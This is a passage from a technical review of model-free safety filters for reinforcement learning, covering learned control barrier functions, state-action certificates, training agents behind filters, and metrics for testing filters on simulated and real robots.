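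Ordinary Q-learning discounts future rewards by a factor γ below 1. Its update is therefore a contraction, so each update multiplies old errors by at most γ. If every update adds a new error of up to ε, the total stays below ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε for γ = 0.99. The safety equation has no discount, so old errors can persist at full size.

The equation also has more than one solution. If the cart stands still 3 cells from the wall, keeping its speed leaves the state unchanged, and the equation for this action becomes Q = min{3, max over u′ of Q(x, u′)}. The correct value is 3, but 1 also satisfies the equation if the value of accelerating is at most 1. He et al. prove that the correct function is the largest solution, and that any other solution is still a valid state-action CBF, with a smaller safe set, as long as it is zero or positive somewhere.

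The main difficulty is that errors in approximate solutions can accumulate. If each update lowers the value for the standing cart by 0.01, the value drops below zero after 301 updates, and the filter rejects standing still. Overestimates are more dangerous. If an action leads unavoidably to h = −1 after 200 steps, an error of +0.01 at each step can add up to 2 and make the action look safe.

A discount factor restores the contraction but changes the problem, because collisions further in the future count for less. He et al. trained with and without discounting. Both versions stabilized numerically and gave similar safe sets, which is reassuring for that example but doesn't bound the error.

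### Three ways to train the function

He and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with two other training methods that need more prior knowledge. In the table, β = 1 − η is the fraction of the barrier's value that must remain after one step, and ε is the largest learning error.

| Training method | What the designer supplies | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Transitions | None once there are learning errors |
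| Expert controller | Transitions and a controller that is safe from some set of starting states | Safe if the constraint is tightened by 2ε/(1 − β) |
| Known CBF | Transitions and a valid CBF B | Safe if the constraint is tightened by 2βε/(1 − β) |

With a known CBF, training is ordinary regression, in which a network learns to predict the label min{h(x), B(x′)/β} for each transition. This is useful in the rare case where the designer has a valid barrier but no dynamics model.

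The expert method needs less. The designer must be able to run the expert controller but needs neither its formula nor the exact set of states from which it is safe. A starting state counts as safe if the expert's run respects the constraints and reaches a terminal set, such as the goal, within a fixed time. Training fits a state function q as well as Q, under three requirements:

- q(x) ≤ 0 in states from which the expert is not safe.
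- Q(x, u) ≥ βq(x) for the expert's own action in safe states.
- q(x′) ≥ Q(x, u) for every allowed action in safe states.

The safe set is the set of states where q ≥ 0. In this set, the expert's action always passes the filter, and every action that passes leads to another state in the set. The filter can therefore accept actions the expert would not have chosen.

If the inequalities for Q hold only up to an error of ε, the filter has to accept slightly negative values of Q, down to −βt − ε, where t = 2ε/(1 − β). The expert's action then still passes in any state with q ≥ −t. Any action that passes leads to q(x′) ≥ −βt − 2ε = −t, so the system never leaves the set where q ≥ −t. If training also ensures that q ≤ h − t, every state in this set satisfies h ≥ 0.

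In their experiment, He and colleagues found ε = 0.083 with β = 0.1. The required tightening is 2 × 0.083/(1 − 0.1) = 0.184, which is within the 0.2 they used. A larger β would have required more tightening, which shrinks the safe set. Their h is the smallest of several margins, including the speed v and its distance from the limit, 1 − v, so it never exceeds 0.5. With the same ε, a β above about 0.67 would leave no safe set.

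The weak point is ε. After checking the inequalities at the training samples, He and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on averages of independent samples, to extend them to all states with high confidence. But Hoeffding's inequality can only limit the share of states where the conditions fail, so some failures remain possible. It also requires fresh samples that were not used in training.

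### A car among four obstacles

The experiment uses a simulated car with four state variables (two for position, one for speed and one for heading) and two actions, acceleration and steering. The car has to reach the centre of an arena without hitting any of four round obstacles.

For the expert method, He and colleagues used a potential-field controller, which attracts the car to the goal and repels it from obstacles. They ran it from 10,000 random starting states for 200 steps each. For reinforcement learning, they sampled a million random pairs of states and actions, including states outside the constraints. A grid with only ten values for each of the six variables would have the same number of points.

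The expert-trained filter steered the car around the obstacles from every starting state except one, where the expert itself got stuck inside an obstacle. That state was outside the learned safe set, so the failure doesn't contradict the theory. The filter trained by reinforcement learning had a larger safe set and also succeeded from this state.

He and colleagues then compared the second filter with one that uses a learned dynamics model and a learned CBF. They tested the filters from 141 starting states that lie in both safe sets. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied all constraints.

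| Controller | No filter | Filter with learned model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field, attraction only | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Full potential field | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| DDPG, no safety penalty | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| DDPG with safety penalty | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

An agent trained with the state-action constraint in place was also safe in every run and had a lower cost than either filtered DDPG agent. Model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model at every step, was safe in every run with a horizon of 20 steps, but it took 33 milliseconds per action, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 for the state-action filter.

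The training method without a guarantee thus gave the best results. With the DDPG agent that had no safety penalty, the filter failed in 5 of 141 runs, all from states that its certificate marked as safe. He et al. think the filter with a learned model did worse because errors in the model and in the CBF compounded. The model may also have been poor. Its mean square error of 0.000238 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.015, while the car's position changes by at most 0.05 in a step.

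### Learning the boundary between safe and unsafe actions

For control-affine dynamics, the barrier condition has the form

a(x)·u ≥ b(x), with a = L_g h and b = −L_f h − α(h).

A discriminating hyperplane separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to output the hyperplane's coefficients a and b directly, without the barrier function h or the dynamics terms f and g. The filter remains a quadratic program if the action limits are linear.

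Their supervised version assumes the designer already knows a safe set where some action can always keep the system inside. The program samples states in this set, holds each of many random actions for a short lookahead time and records whether the system has left the set. The network then learns the line that best separates safe from unsafe actions, with a heavier penalty for accepting an unsafe action than for rejecting a safe one.

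The lookahead time has much the same effect as the decay rate η. For the cart whose action is its velocity, with a wall at x = 1, holding u for T seconds is safe if x + uT ≤ 1, so the cap on u is (1 − x)/T. With 0.1-second steps, the barrier condition gives a cap of 10η(1 − x). The two caps are equal if η = 0.1/T, so a lookahead of 0.5 seconds corresponds to η = 0.2. In a simulation with a four-variable car, longer lookaheads likewise made the filter intervene earlier.

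Labelling takes a lot of data. For a pendulum with two state variables, Lavanakul and colleagues drew 10,000 states and 300 actions per state in each of 400 training rounds, or 1.2 billion simulated transitions in total. This is practical only in a simulator that can start from any state.

Their other version does not need a known safe set. A reinforcement learning agent chooses a and b, and its reward is positive if the next state satisfies the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. He et al. object that this is still reward shaping without a formal guarantee, and that a single linear constraint may be too conservative.

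Both versions of the filter can be reused across tasks without retraining. Each was tested on three tasks with a cart-pole whose cart had to stay within 0.5 of the centre. The supervised filter allowed no violations, and the one trained by reinforcement learning allowed far fewer than a Lagrangian agent. On HalfCheetah, where the designer had no known safe set to supply, the filter allowed as many violations as the Lagrangian agent. Lavanakul and colleagues observed that the task policy visited states that differed from those the filter was trained on.

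### Ordinary value functions as barriers

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) obtains a barrier from standard, discounted reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each safe step, and the episode ends with a reward of 0 when the agent reaches an unsafe state. If the agent can stay safe forever, the best possible return is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 100 for γ = 0.99. If a violation is unavoidable within k steps, the return is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is 9.6 for k = 10 and the same γ.

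Any threshold R between these values separates the two kinds of state, and h = V − R is then a valid discrete-time CBF. The filter keeps a proposed action if Q(x, u) ≥ R and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q.

The wide gap allows for large errors in the learned value. If every doomed state leads to a violation within H steps, the proof holds for errors of up to γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)). This limit is 45 for H = 10, but only 2.5 for H = 300. The discount keeps learning errors bounded, unlike in the equation of He and colleagues, but it also makes late violations hard to distinguish from lasting safety. Tan and colleagues use R = 50, and a doomed state that can avoid a violation for 69 steps or more already has a value above 50.

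Tan and colleagues' cart-pole experiments also show that an agent can perform well even when its value function is a poor barrier. One standard network earned an average return of 493 out of 500, but its value function met the conditions for a CBF at only 48% of the sampled states. A successful agent rarely visits dangerous states, so training does little to correct its value estimates there. They raised the share to nearly 100% by limiting the network's output to the range of possible values and training it directly on known unsafe states. The filter still did not keep every episode safe when the proposed actions were random.

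In experiments on three simulated walking robots, the value function was trained entirely on previously recorded data. On two of the robots, recordings of random actions produced a better filter than recordings of experts or any other data tested, probably because the test also used random actions. Training on recorded data avoids new violations, but the recordings must already contain some violations.

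### Certificates that learn together with the policy

A barrier can also be trained alongside the policy it is meant to certify. In *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) train a barrier network to reduce violations of the barrier conditions on the policy's own transitions, and train the policy to satisfy the same conditions.

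The usual one-step condition can be extended to k steps, which in discrete time gives a condition such as h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵏh(x₀). A longer test relies less than a one-step test on the network's possibly wrong value for the next state and more on what actually happened, but its result varies more from run to run. The multi-step loss balances one-step and longer tests, and a further weight corrects for using data collected by an earlier version of the policy.

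Yang and colleagues report almost no violations in classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving. However, recorded transitions show only what the policy did, so the certificate applies only to that policy. It doesn't show that a filter could correct a different agent's actions from the same states.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses one function to certify both safety and arrival at a goal. Separate conditions can conflict. In the paper's test of a model-based controller, a quadrotor got stuck in front of a wall because the pull of the goal and the push of the barrier cancelled out.

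The agent learns the expected total cost V(x), where the cost of a step is the distance to the goal and a collision has a large fixed cost. States with V below a threshold c count as safe, so c − V serves as the barrier function h. Training also requires V to decrease as the system moves, which should bring the quadrotor to its goal.

The agent had fewer violations during training than three other model-free methods, and the learned controllers also worked on a small physical quadrotor. But the learned function marked some unsafe positions at the corner of an obstacle as safe. The theory allows such errors because it only requires V to fall on average over the states in the data, so a rise near one corner can be offset by falls elsewhere. The proof also assumes that V already separates safe from unsafe states, which is the property that most needs checking.

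### Tracking a safe velocity

Some designs rely on a known part of the system's structure instead of learning a certificate. Many robots come with a controller that makes them follow a commanded velocity. In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) filter this velocity command instead of the motor forces.

Let p be the robot's position, or its joint angles for an arm, and let h depend only on p. The commanded velocity w must satisfy

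∇h(p)·w ≥ −αh(p),

with a positive constant α. This condition contains no masses, forces or friction. An agent whose actions are velocity commands can work directly with such a filter, which is again a quadratic program.

The real robot follows the command with some delay. Suppose that the velocity error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt) and that h has a slope of at most 1. The robot then stays safe if λ > α and, at the start,

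h ≥ (velocity error)/(λ − α).

For example, with λ = 1 and α = 0.2 per second, a robot whose initial velocity error is 0.4 metres per second must start at least half a metre from the obstacle. The robot's approach to the boundary must be slower than its controller's correction of errors.

Molnar and colleagues simulated a point mass with a tracking gain of 1 per second. It avoided two obstacles with α = 0.1 and 0.2 but not with 0.5 and 1. The failure at 0.5 shows that λ is not simply the gain. The error shrinks more slowly than the gain suggests because their simple controller does not account for changes in the commanded velocity. The same approach guided a simulated Segway, a real drone and a real four-legged robot around obstacles.

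The designer still needs to know λ, which manufacturers often don't provide. Molnar and colleagues suggest starting with a very small α and raising it gradually. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, estimate λ from data instead. They train a network to measure how fast the tracking error shrinks, bound how often the estimate fails and widen the safety condition accordingly. They tested the method on a UR5e robot arm.

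### Funnel control

Funnel control keeps a measured output y within a distance ψ(t) of a reference path, where ψ may change over time. Lanza, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *A model-free approach to control barrier functions using funnel control*, connect it to CBFs through the barrier function

h = ½(ψ² − ‖e‖²),

where e is the deviation from the path. The action is u = −ke/h with a positive constant k. It pushes the output back towards the path, and the push grows without limit as h approaches zero, much like the safeguard of Cohen and Belta.

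The proof does not need to know the dynamics. Near the boundary, the push raises h at a rate of at least a/h, where a is an unknown positive constant, while all other effects lower h at a rate of at most M. For any positive a, M and h,

a/h − M ≥ −(M²/4a)h,

so the barrier condition holds with a linear α. The designer never has to calculate a or M. With ψ = 1, k = 1 and an action that changes the output directly, a steady drift of 2 holds the output at a deviation of 0.62, and a drift of 20 holds it at 0.95.

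The design assumes no limits on the size of actions, equal numbers of inputs and outputs, a positive definite input gain, and internal variables that stay bounded as long as the output does. It also requires relative degree one. The 2026 sequel by Lanza and colleagues extends the approach to any relative degree, still without requiring full-state measurements.

Funnel control is a restrictive filter for a learning agent. The agent can vary k within a chosen range, but when the output is exactly on the path, the only permitted action is zero. Other actions may well be safe there, but the filter can't identify them without the unknown constants. The method suits an agent that chooses the reference path and leaves the tracking to the funnel controller.

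### Errors in the model or in the certificate

In a filter with a learned model and a learned barrier, the two errors add up. If the predicted state is wrong by up to e, the barrier by up to ε, and the barrier has a Lipschitz constant of L, the error in the predicted barrier value can reach Le + ε. A state-action certificate has only one source of error, but that error isn't necessarily smaller, because the network has more input variables and usually needs more data.

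A model is also easier to check during operation. At every step, the controller can compare the predicted state with the measured one and widen the safety margin if they disagree. A state-action certificate covers the whole future, so no single measurement can confirm it. The controller can compare the two sides of the safety Bellman equation after each step, but small mismatches may add up over the many steps before a collision. The certificate also needs retraining if someone moves an obstacle.

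Violations during training are the greater problem for real machines, and He and colleagues call them inevitable during data collection. A learned dynamics model can reduce them. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) repeatedly fits such a model, enlarges a certified region and collects new data only inside that region. The method is designed for zero violations during training, but the procedure as a whole has no formal guarantee.

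A safety filter can test actions in a simulator, so that violations happen there instead of on the real machine. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) uses a safeguard that queries a simulator to find a safe action. On Safety Gym, the method had no violations and achieved about 95% of the reward of leading safe reinforcement learning methods. The safeguard needs no equations for f and g, but it still relies on the simulator as a model of the dynamics.

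## Training the agent behind the filter

A safety filter protects the system but complicates the agent's learning, because the executed action may differ from the one the policy proposed. The learning algorithm then has two actions but observes the reward and next state only for the executed one.

Most of the algorithms below train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the action-value function Q(x, u). Training shifts the actor's actions in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. Because the filter can change the action the actor proposes, the designer must decide whether to use the proposed or the filtered action when training the critic, and which of them to input to the critic when updating the actor.

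### One outcome, two actions

The cart moves 0.1u metres per step towards a wall at 1 metre. With η = 0.2 and the cart at 0.5 metres, the filter caps its velocity u at 1 metre per second. If the reward is minus the distance, in centimetres, between the cart's next position and a target at 0.55 metres, the best action is 0.5 metres per second.

| Proposed | Executed | Reward | Reward if the proposal reached the cart |
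|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | −5 | −15 |
| 3 | 1 | −5 | −25 |

A critic trained on the proposed action learns a value of −5 for proposing 3. This value is off by 20 for the cart alone, and it is correct for the cart and filter together only while the filter stays the same. If the designer raises η to 0.6, the filter's cap rises to 3, and proposing 3 then moves the cart 25 centimetres past the target.

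Suppose the actor proposes 3 and explores by adding random noise of up to 1 in either direction. The filter replaces every proposal between 2 and 4 with 1, so they all earn −5 and the critic has no data favoring lower proposals. Crediting the reward to the executed action instead of the proposed one corrects the label, but every sample then has the same action, 1, so the data do not show whether a slower cart would do better.

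Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. They compare treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy and differentiating through it. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same for both designs, so the choice affects how well training works but not the best result it could reach. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. With suitable remedies, however, that design matched or outperformed the other across a range of environments.

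A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1, proposals of 2 and 3 earn −6 and −7 instead of −5, which gives the agent a reason to move back towards 1. The penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because a policy can always avoid it by proposing the action that the filter would have executed. But a policy that explores with random noise incurs penalties near the boundary, so a large weight keeps it away from the boundary. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none in earlier work, and a later study confirmed this on a real quadrotor.

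### A network that imitates past corrections

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car whose policy proposes to drive into an obstacle while the filter steers around it. An ordinary update involves searching for improvements near the collision course, which the car never took. They argue that the search should start from the route the car drove.

Their remedy is to add all earlier corrections to the policy's output:

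u_executed = policy's output + sum of earlier rounds' corrections + new correction.

In the cart example, the first policy proposes 3 and the filter corrects it by −2. In the next round, the agent's proposal starts at 3 − 2 = 1. With exploration noise added, about half of its proposals now fall below the cap and reach the cart unchanged, so the agent can discover that 0.5 is better.

Computing this sum exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving every earlier quadratic program in sequence at each step. Cheng and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the sum from the state. The filter still checks the combined proposal, so errors in this network do not weaken the safety guarantee.

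They do cost a performance guarantee. With the exact sum and TRPO as the learning algorithm, the expected return J satisfies

J(new policy before its latest correction) ≥ J(previous executed policy) − 2λγδ/(1 − γ)².

Here δ limits how much TRPO may change the policy in one update, and λ bounds the expected gain or loss from following the new policy for one step. With the approximate sum, this bound is not guaranteed to hold.

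In practice this is a small loss. For a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is 19,800λδ, so the bound allows a large drop in return anyway. The bound also describes the policy without the latest correction, which is not the policy that the system runs, though Cheng and colleagues argue that this correction quickly shrinks to zero during training.

### Differentiating through the filter

Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, object that the imitation network may be inaccurate, and that the learning algorithm's loss functions still ignore the corrections. They drop the network and make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic trains on executed actions, and the actor tries to maximise Q(x, u_executed). By the chain rule, the actor receives the gradient

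(∂u_executed/∂u_proposed)ᵀ ∇Q(x, u_executed).

The matrix in brackets, the filter's Jacobian, describes how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposed one. It is the identity matrix when the filter does not intervene. When the filter enforces one linear constraint a·u ≥ b and the actions have no other limits, it is

∂u_executed/∂u_proposed = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

Multiplying by this matrix removes the part of the gradient that points along a. Consider a robot on a plane that may move east at no more than 1 metre per second. It proposes 3 east and 1 north, and the filter executes 1 east and 1 north. If the critic's gradient is −2 east and 0.5 north, the actor receives 0 east and 0.5 north. It learns to move north faster but not to move east more slowly, although moving east more slowly would raise the critic's estimate. The filter holds the eastward speed at 1 whether the robot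 proposes 3 or 2.9, so a small change in the proposed eastward speed has no effect. The cart moves along only one direction, so its actor receives no gradient.

With several constraints, the filter's Jacobian comes from the optimality conditions of the quadratic program. At the solution, the correction is a weighted sum of the directions of the active constraints, and each of these constraints holds with equality. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system for the Jacobian. Training is slower because every update has to solve a batch of quadratic programs, but at run time the filter still solves only one per step.

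*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when a filter replaces each unsafe proposal with the closest safe action, the gradient loses at least one direction, and training can get stuck at such proposals indefinitely. A ray mask instead moves actions along a line towards the centre of the set of safe actions. Different unsafe proposals on the same line then lead to different executed actions, so the gradient keeps every direction.

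Emam and colleagues tested their method with SAC and a Gaussian process that learned an unknown disturbance. They compared it with SAC behind an ordinary filter, with and without an imitation network, and ran each method with ten random seeds. None of the methods violated the constraints.

In one task, a unicycle robot drives to a goal between round obstacles. Differentiating through the filter helped only slightly, which they attribute to the smooth corrections that round obstacles produce. Adding short simulated runs from the learned model helped more. The other task is a variant of Cheng and colleagues' five-car chain, in which the filter can make the controlled car brake or accelerate sharply. The agent learned much faster with the differentiable filter. With an ordinary filter and no imitation network, it failed to learn a useful policy in several trials.

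*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the gradient matters. Cinun and Hu trained a four-legged robot behind a filter that requires the robot to be able to stop without a collision. A formula gives the filter's output, so its Jacobian is easy to compute. When they replaced the Jacobian with the identity matrix, success in the simulated environments least like the training ones fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

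The identity matrix implies that a larger proposal always produces a larger executed action. If the goal lies behind an obstacle, the critic's gradient may point into the obstacle. Training then moves the actor's proposals further in that direction, while the filter cancels each change. This could explain the collapse.

In the same study, not every filter sped up learning. With the study's own filter, the robot reached 90% success in training with 31% fewer transitions than with plain SAC. But agents whose filters checked only the current state needed about 5 to 7% more.

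### When the obstacles change after training

A critic trained behind a filter learns low values around obstacles, because the filter diverts the robot there. If someone moves the obstacles, these values are wrong. Emam and colleagues avoid this by changing one term in the critic's training target. The usual target for Q(x, u_executed) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next executed action. Their modular version uses the next proposed action instead, as if the filter would leave it unchanged. The critic then learns the task as it would be without obstacles, while the filter still protects the robot.

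The trained policies were tested on 200 new obstacle layouts for the unicycle and 200 for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The table shows the share of layouts in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training method | Unicycle | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without obstacles or filter | 81% | 87% |
| SAC with ordinary filter | 21% | 34% |
| Differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
| Differentiable filter, modular version | 63% | 69% |

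Changing the critic's target helped the unicycle adapt to new layouts, but differentiating through the filter did not. The drawback of changing the target is that the modular critic has to extrapolate the values of actions that the filter has never let through.

### Asking the critic about rejected actions

Kushwaha and Biron train the critic on the executed actions rather than the actions the policy proposed. To calculate the critic's target, they run the filter on the policy's next proposed action. They prove that this critic estimates the value of the filtered policy. They argue that a critic trained on proposed actions is inconsistent, because those actions did not produce the recorded next states. This is true if the critic is supposed to describe the system alone, but a critic trained on proposed actions can still consistently describe the system together with a fixed filter.

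Their actor, however, is trained to maximise the critic's estimate for the unfiltered proposal. In the cart example, the critic was trained only on velocities up to 1, but the actor is updated using the critic's estimate for 3. If the critic overestimates the value of 3, the actor keeps proposing 3 and the filter keeps executing 1, so no data are collected at 3 to correct the estimate.

Kushwaha and Biron discourage such proposals by penalising the squared shortfall in the barrier condition. If one unit of action changes h by b, a proposal that is e units too large incurs a penalty of (be)². For their quadrotor b is 0.0022, so exceeding the limit by a full unit incurs a penalty of only about 0.000005, while an episode's return is close to 200. The printed penalty weight is 1, so the penalty can hardly influence the actor in this task. Dividing the shortfall by b would solve the problem by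 converting it into a distance between actions.

### When filtering costs no final performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter can take away some of an agent's options without lowering the best return the agent can reach. They start from the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in this set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

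Suppose that training starts inside the set, rewards are bounded, and neither the dynamics nor the filter changes over time. The theorem then has three parts:

- The agent never fails during training.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter, provided that its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold.
- If a policy's return behind the filter is within ε of the best possible, it is also within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

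The proof of the last part compares two Bellman equations. Let φ(x, u) be the filter's output. Behind the filter, the best value satisfies

V(x) = max over all u of {r(x, φ(x, u)) + γE[V(x′)]},

where x′ is the state that follows φ(x, u). If the agent has no filter but may choose only safe actions, the equation is

V(x) = max over safe u of {r(x, u) + γE[V(x′)]}.

As u ranges over all actions, φ(x, u) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so both equations maximize over the same options. Since γ is less than 1, they share a single bounded solution, so the optimal values are equal.

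The argument holds even if the filter makes large corrections and the agent doesn't know about the filter. But the theorem does not bound how long learning takes, and aliasing can slow it down.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drives to a goal between pillars, and in the other it follows a circle inside a square wall. Their stricter filter simulates the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car comes to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five runs of each task. A filter that used only a learned value function allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or constrained policy optimization, a standard constrained RL method. The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of both baselines.

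The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator. The stricter filter also needs the simulator at every step to predict what the car will do, so the experiment does not show that an agent with unknown dynamics could obtain such a filter safely.

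A CBF filter built on a learned model is rarely perfect as the theorem defines it. Its margin for model error blocks some safe actions, and even with an exact model, a decay rate below 1 blocks fast approaches to the boundary. For such a filter, the same argument shows only that the agent can reach the best return among the policies the filter permits.

Suppose the cart starts at 0.5 and has to get within 5 centimetres of the wall. A perfect filter lets it do this in one step, at 4.5 metres per second. With η = 0.2 and no margin, it takes 11 steps. With the earlier margin of 0.02 metres, which stops the cart 10 centimetres short of the wall, it never succeeds, however long the agent trains. But if the margin is too small, the theorem no longer guarantees safe training.

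### Training with a filter and running without one

The theorem assumes that the filter stays in place after training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, want to remove it, because a humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. They filter actions during training in simulation and add a reward term,

r_cbf = min(surplus, 0) + exp(−‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²/σ²) − 1.

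The surplus is the margin by which the proposed action satisfies the barrier condition. Both parts are zero if the filter leaves that action unchanged, and negative otherwise.

They first tested this on a simulated robot that drives to a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random environments.

| Training method | With filter at run time | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
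| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, an agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent that had never had one. This is unsurprising, since the filter had prevented collisions that the agent could have learned from. The reward term accounts for nearly all of the improvement without a run-time filter, and the gap between 92.7% and 91.9% could be chance. Training with the filter made a clearer difference when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. The success rate was then 91.7% with both the filter and the reward term in training, and 87.6% with the reward term alone.

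They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran the policy on the real robot without a filter. The barrier for obstacles used only the robot's planar velocity, and the one for stairs used only the motion of the swinging foot, so neither required a model of the full dynamics. The robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the filter and reward term stumbled. Outdoors, it climbed concrete stairs with steps about half as high. These were demonstrations, without published success rates. Even in the simple simulated task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7%, so a designer who needs a guarantee should keep the filter.

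Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, use no filter, even during training. They simulate connected vehicles at an intersection, where the constraints of many vehicles depend on one another and are hard to enforce together online. They check each vehicle's action against the barrier condition for the road edges and for every other vehicle. The penalty is zero if the condition holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation, up to a limit.

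They compared this reward with two common alternatives, one that penalises short distances and one that penalises short times to collision. The score is the number of vehicles that reach their exit, minus collisions and a small penalty for uncomfortable driving.

| Reward | Mean score over all tested settings | Best score | Correction a filter would have made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
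| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column shows the best policy of each type. A well-tuned time-to-collision reward performed almost as well as the barrier reward, so the barrier reward's main benefit was that it was easier to tune. The means depend on which settings the researchers chose to test.

Xu and Alrifaee calculate their reward from a vehicle model. An agent without a model can instead compute h(x′) − (1 − η)h(x) from each recorded transition and use that as the reward. If the filter works, this value is never negative, because the executed action always meets the barrier condition. Any penalty for unsafe proposals then has to be computed with the filter's model.

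### A filter that changes during training

When the agent refits its dynamics model, the filter changes, and the agent faces a new learning problem. In the earlier cart example, the cart is at 0.5 and its target is at 0.55. With a margin of 0.05 metres, the filter changes a proposed action of 3 to 0.5, and the cart earns a reward of 0. After more data have reduced the margin to 0.01, the filter changes the same proposal to 0.9, and the reward is −4.

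A stored record that pairs the proposed action of 3 with a reward of 0 is now wrong, but one that pairs the executed action of 0.5 with that reward is still right because the cart has not changed. Only the value of the next state is out of date, and the program can update it by running the current filter on the policy's next proposal. This is a reason for algorithms that reuse old data to learn from executed actions rather than proposed ones.

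A disturbance observer causes a similar problem within a single run. The filter's output depends on the current disturbance estimate as well as the state, so the same proposed action in the same state can lead to different executed actions. A critic that evaluates proposed actions therefore needs the estimate as an additional input.

The imitation network of Cheng and colleagues also retains corrections that an earlier, less accurate model required, and the agent has to unlearn them. But the filter changes less often, because Cheng and colleagues refit the Gaussian process only between rounds of policy training. The convergence theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes a fixed filter, so it does not cover training across these refits.

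A filter that is too strict can also stay too strict. It blocks actions with uncertain effects, so the agent collects no data on them and the safety margin stays wide. Deliberate data collection can break this cycle, as when a car tests its brakes while the road is still clear, but further policy training does not.

### Choices for a designer, in order

1. **Decide whether the filter will stay after training.** If it will, the simplest design treats it as part of the environment and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. If it will not, add a reward term based on the barrier condition, and judge the policy by its results without the filter.
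2. **Record both actions.** Store the state, the proposed and executed actions, the reward, the next state and the version of the model that the filter used. The program can then recalculate targets after a refit.
3. **Match the recorded action to the algorithm.** TRPO and similar methods adjust the probability of the action that the policy sampled, so they need the proposed action. SAC and other methods that reuse old data should train the critic on executed actions.
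4. **Ask the critic only about actions that the filter would execute.** This requires differentiating through the filter, which is most useful when its corrections are abrupt. Add a penalty on the distance between the two actions, because the gradient vanishes in the directions that the constraints fix.
5. **Refit the model in rounds.** Keep the filter fixed within each round, and collect data where a wide margin blocks actions that the task needs.
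6. **Finish with a fixed filter.** Once new data no longer narrow the margin, choose the largest decay rate that the actuators and error bounds support, and train the policy again without further refits.

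## Testing a filter and recognising its failures

The safety proofs assume that the barrier is valid, that model errors stay within the margin, and that the filter uses no slack. A good test of the finished filter therefore checks these conditions as well as counting violations.

### What to record

At every control step, the program should store the state, h, the proposed and executed actions, the slack, the predicted next h and the margin. Kushwaha and Biron define several useful measures that follow from such a record. A full set would be:

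- the violation rate, meaning the share of steps with h < 0, and separately the share of episodes with at least one such step
- the minimum h in each episode, which shows how deep a violation went or how close a safe run came to one
- the intervention rate, meaning the share of steps where the executed action differs from the proposed one by more than a small threshold
- the share of steps with slack, and the largest slack
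- the coverage, meaning the share of steps where the error in the predicted h is within the margin
- the return.

Any single measure of a filter can mislead. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a violation rate of 0.1% could mean that every episode ends in a crash, or that one episode in a thousand is unsafe from start to finish. A robot that hardly moves also has few violations, as in Kushwaha and Biron's Walker test with η = 0.7. With η = 0.5, the robot was over its speed limit most of the time, even though their filter changed only 6.2% of the actions. A low intervention rate therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned to be safe.

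| What the record shows | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many violations, few interventions | The constraint has no effect, or slack bypasses it | The size of L_g h, the limits and units in h, the slack penalty |
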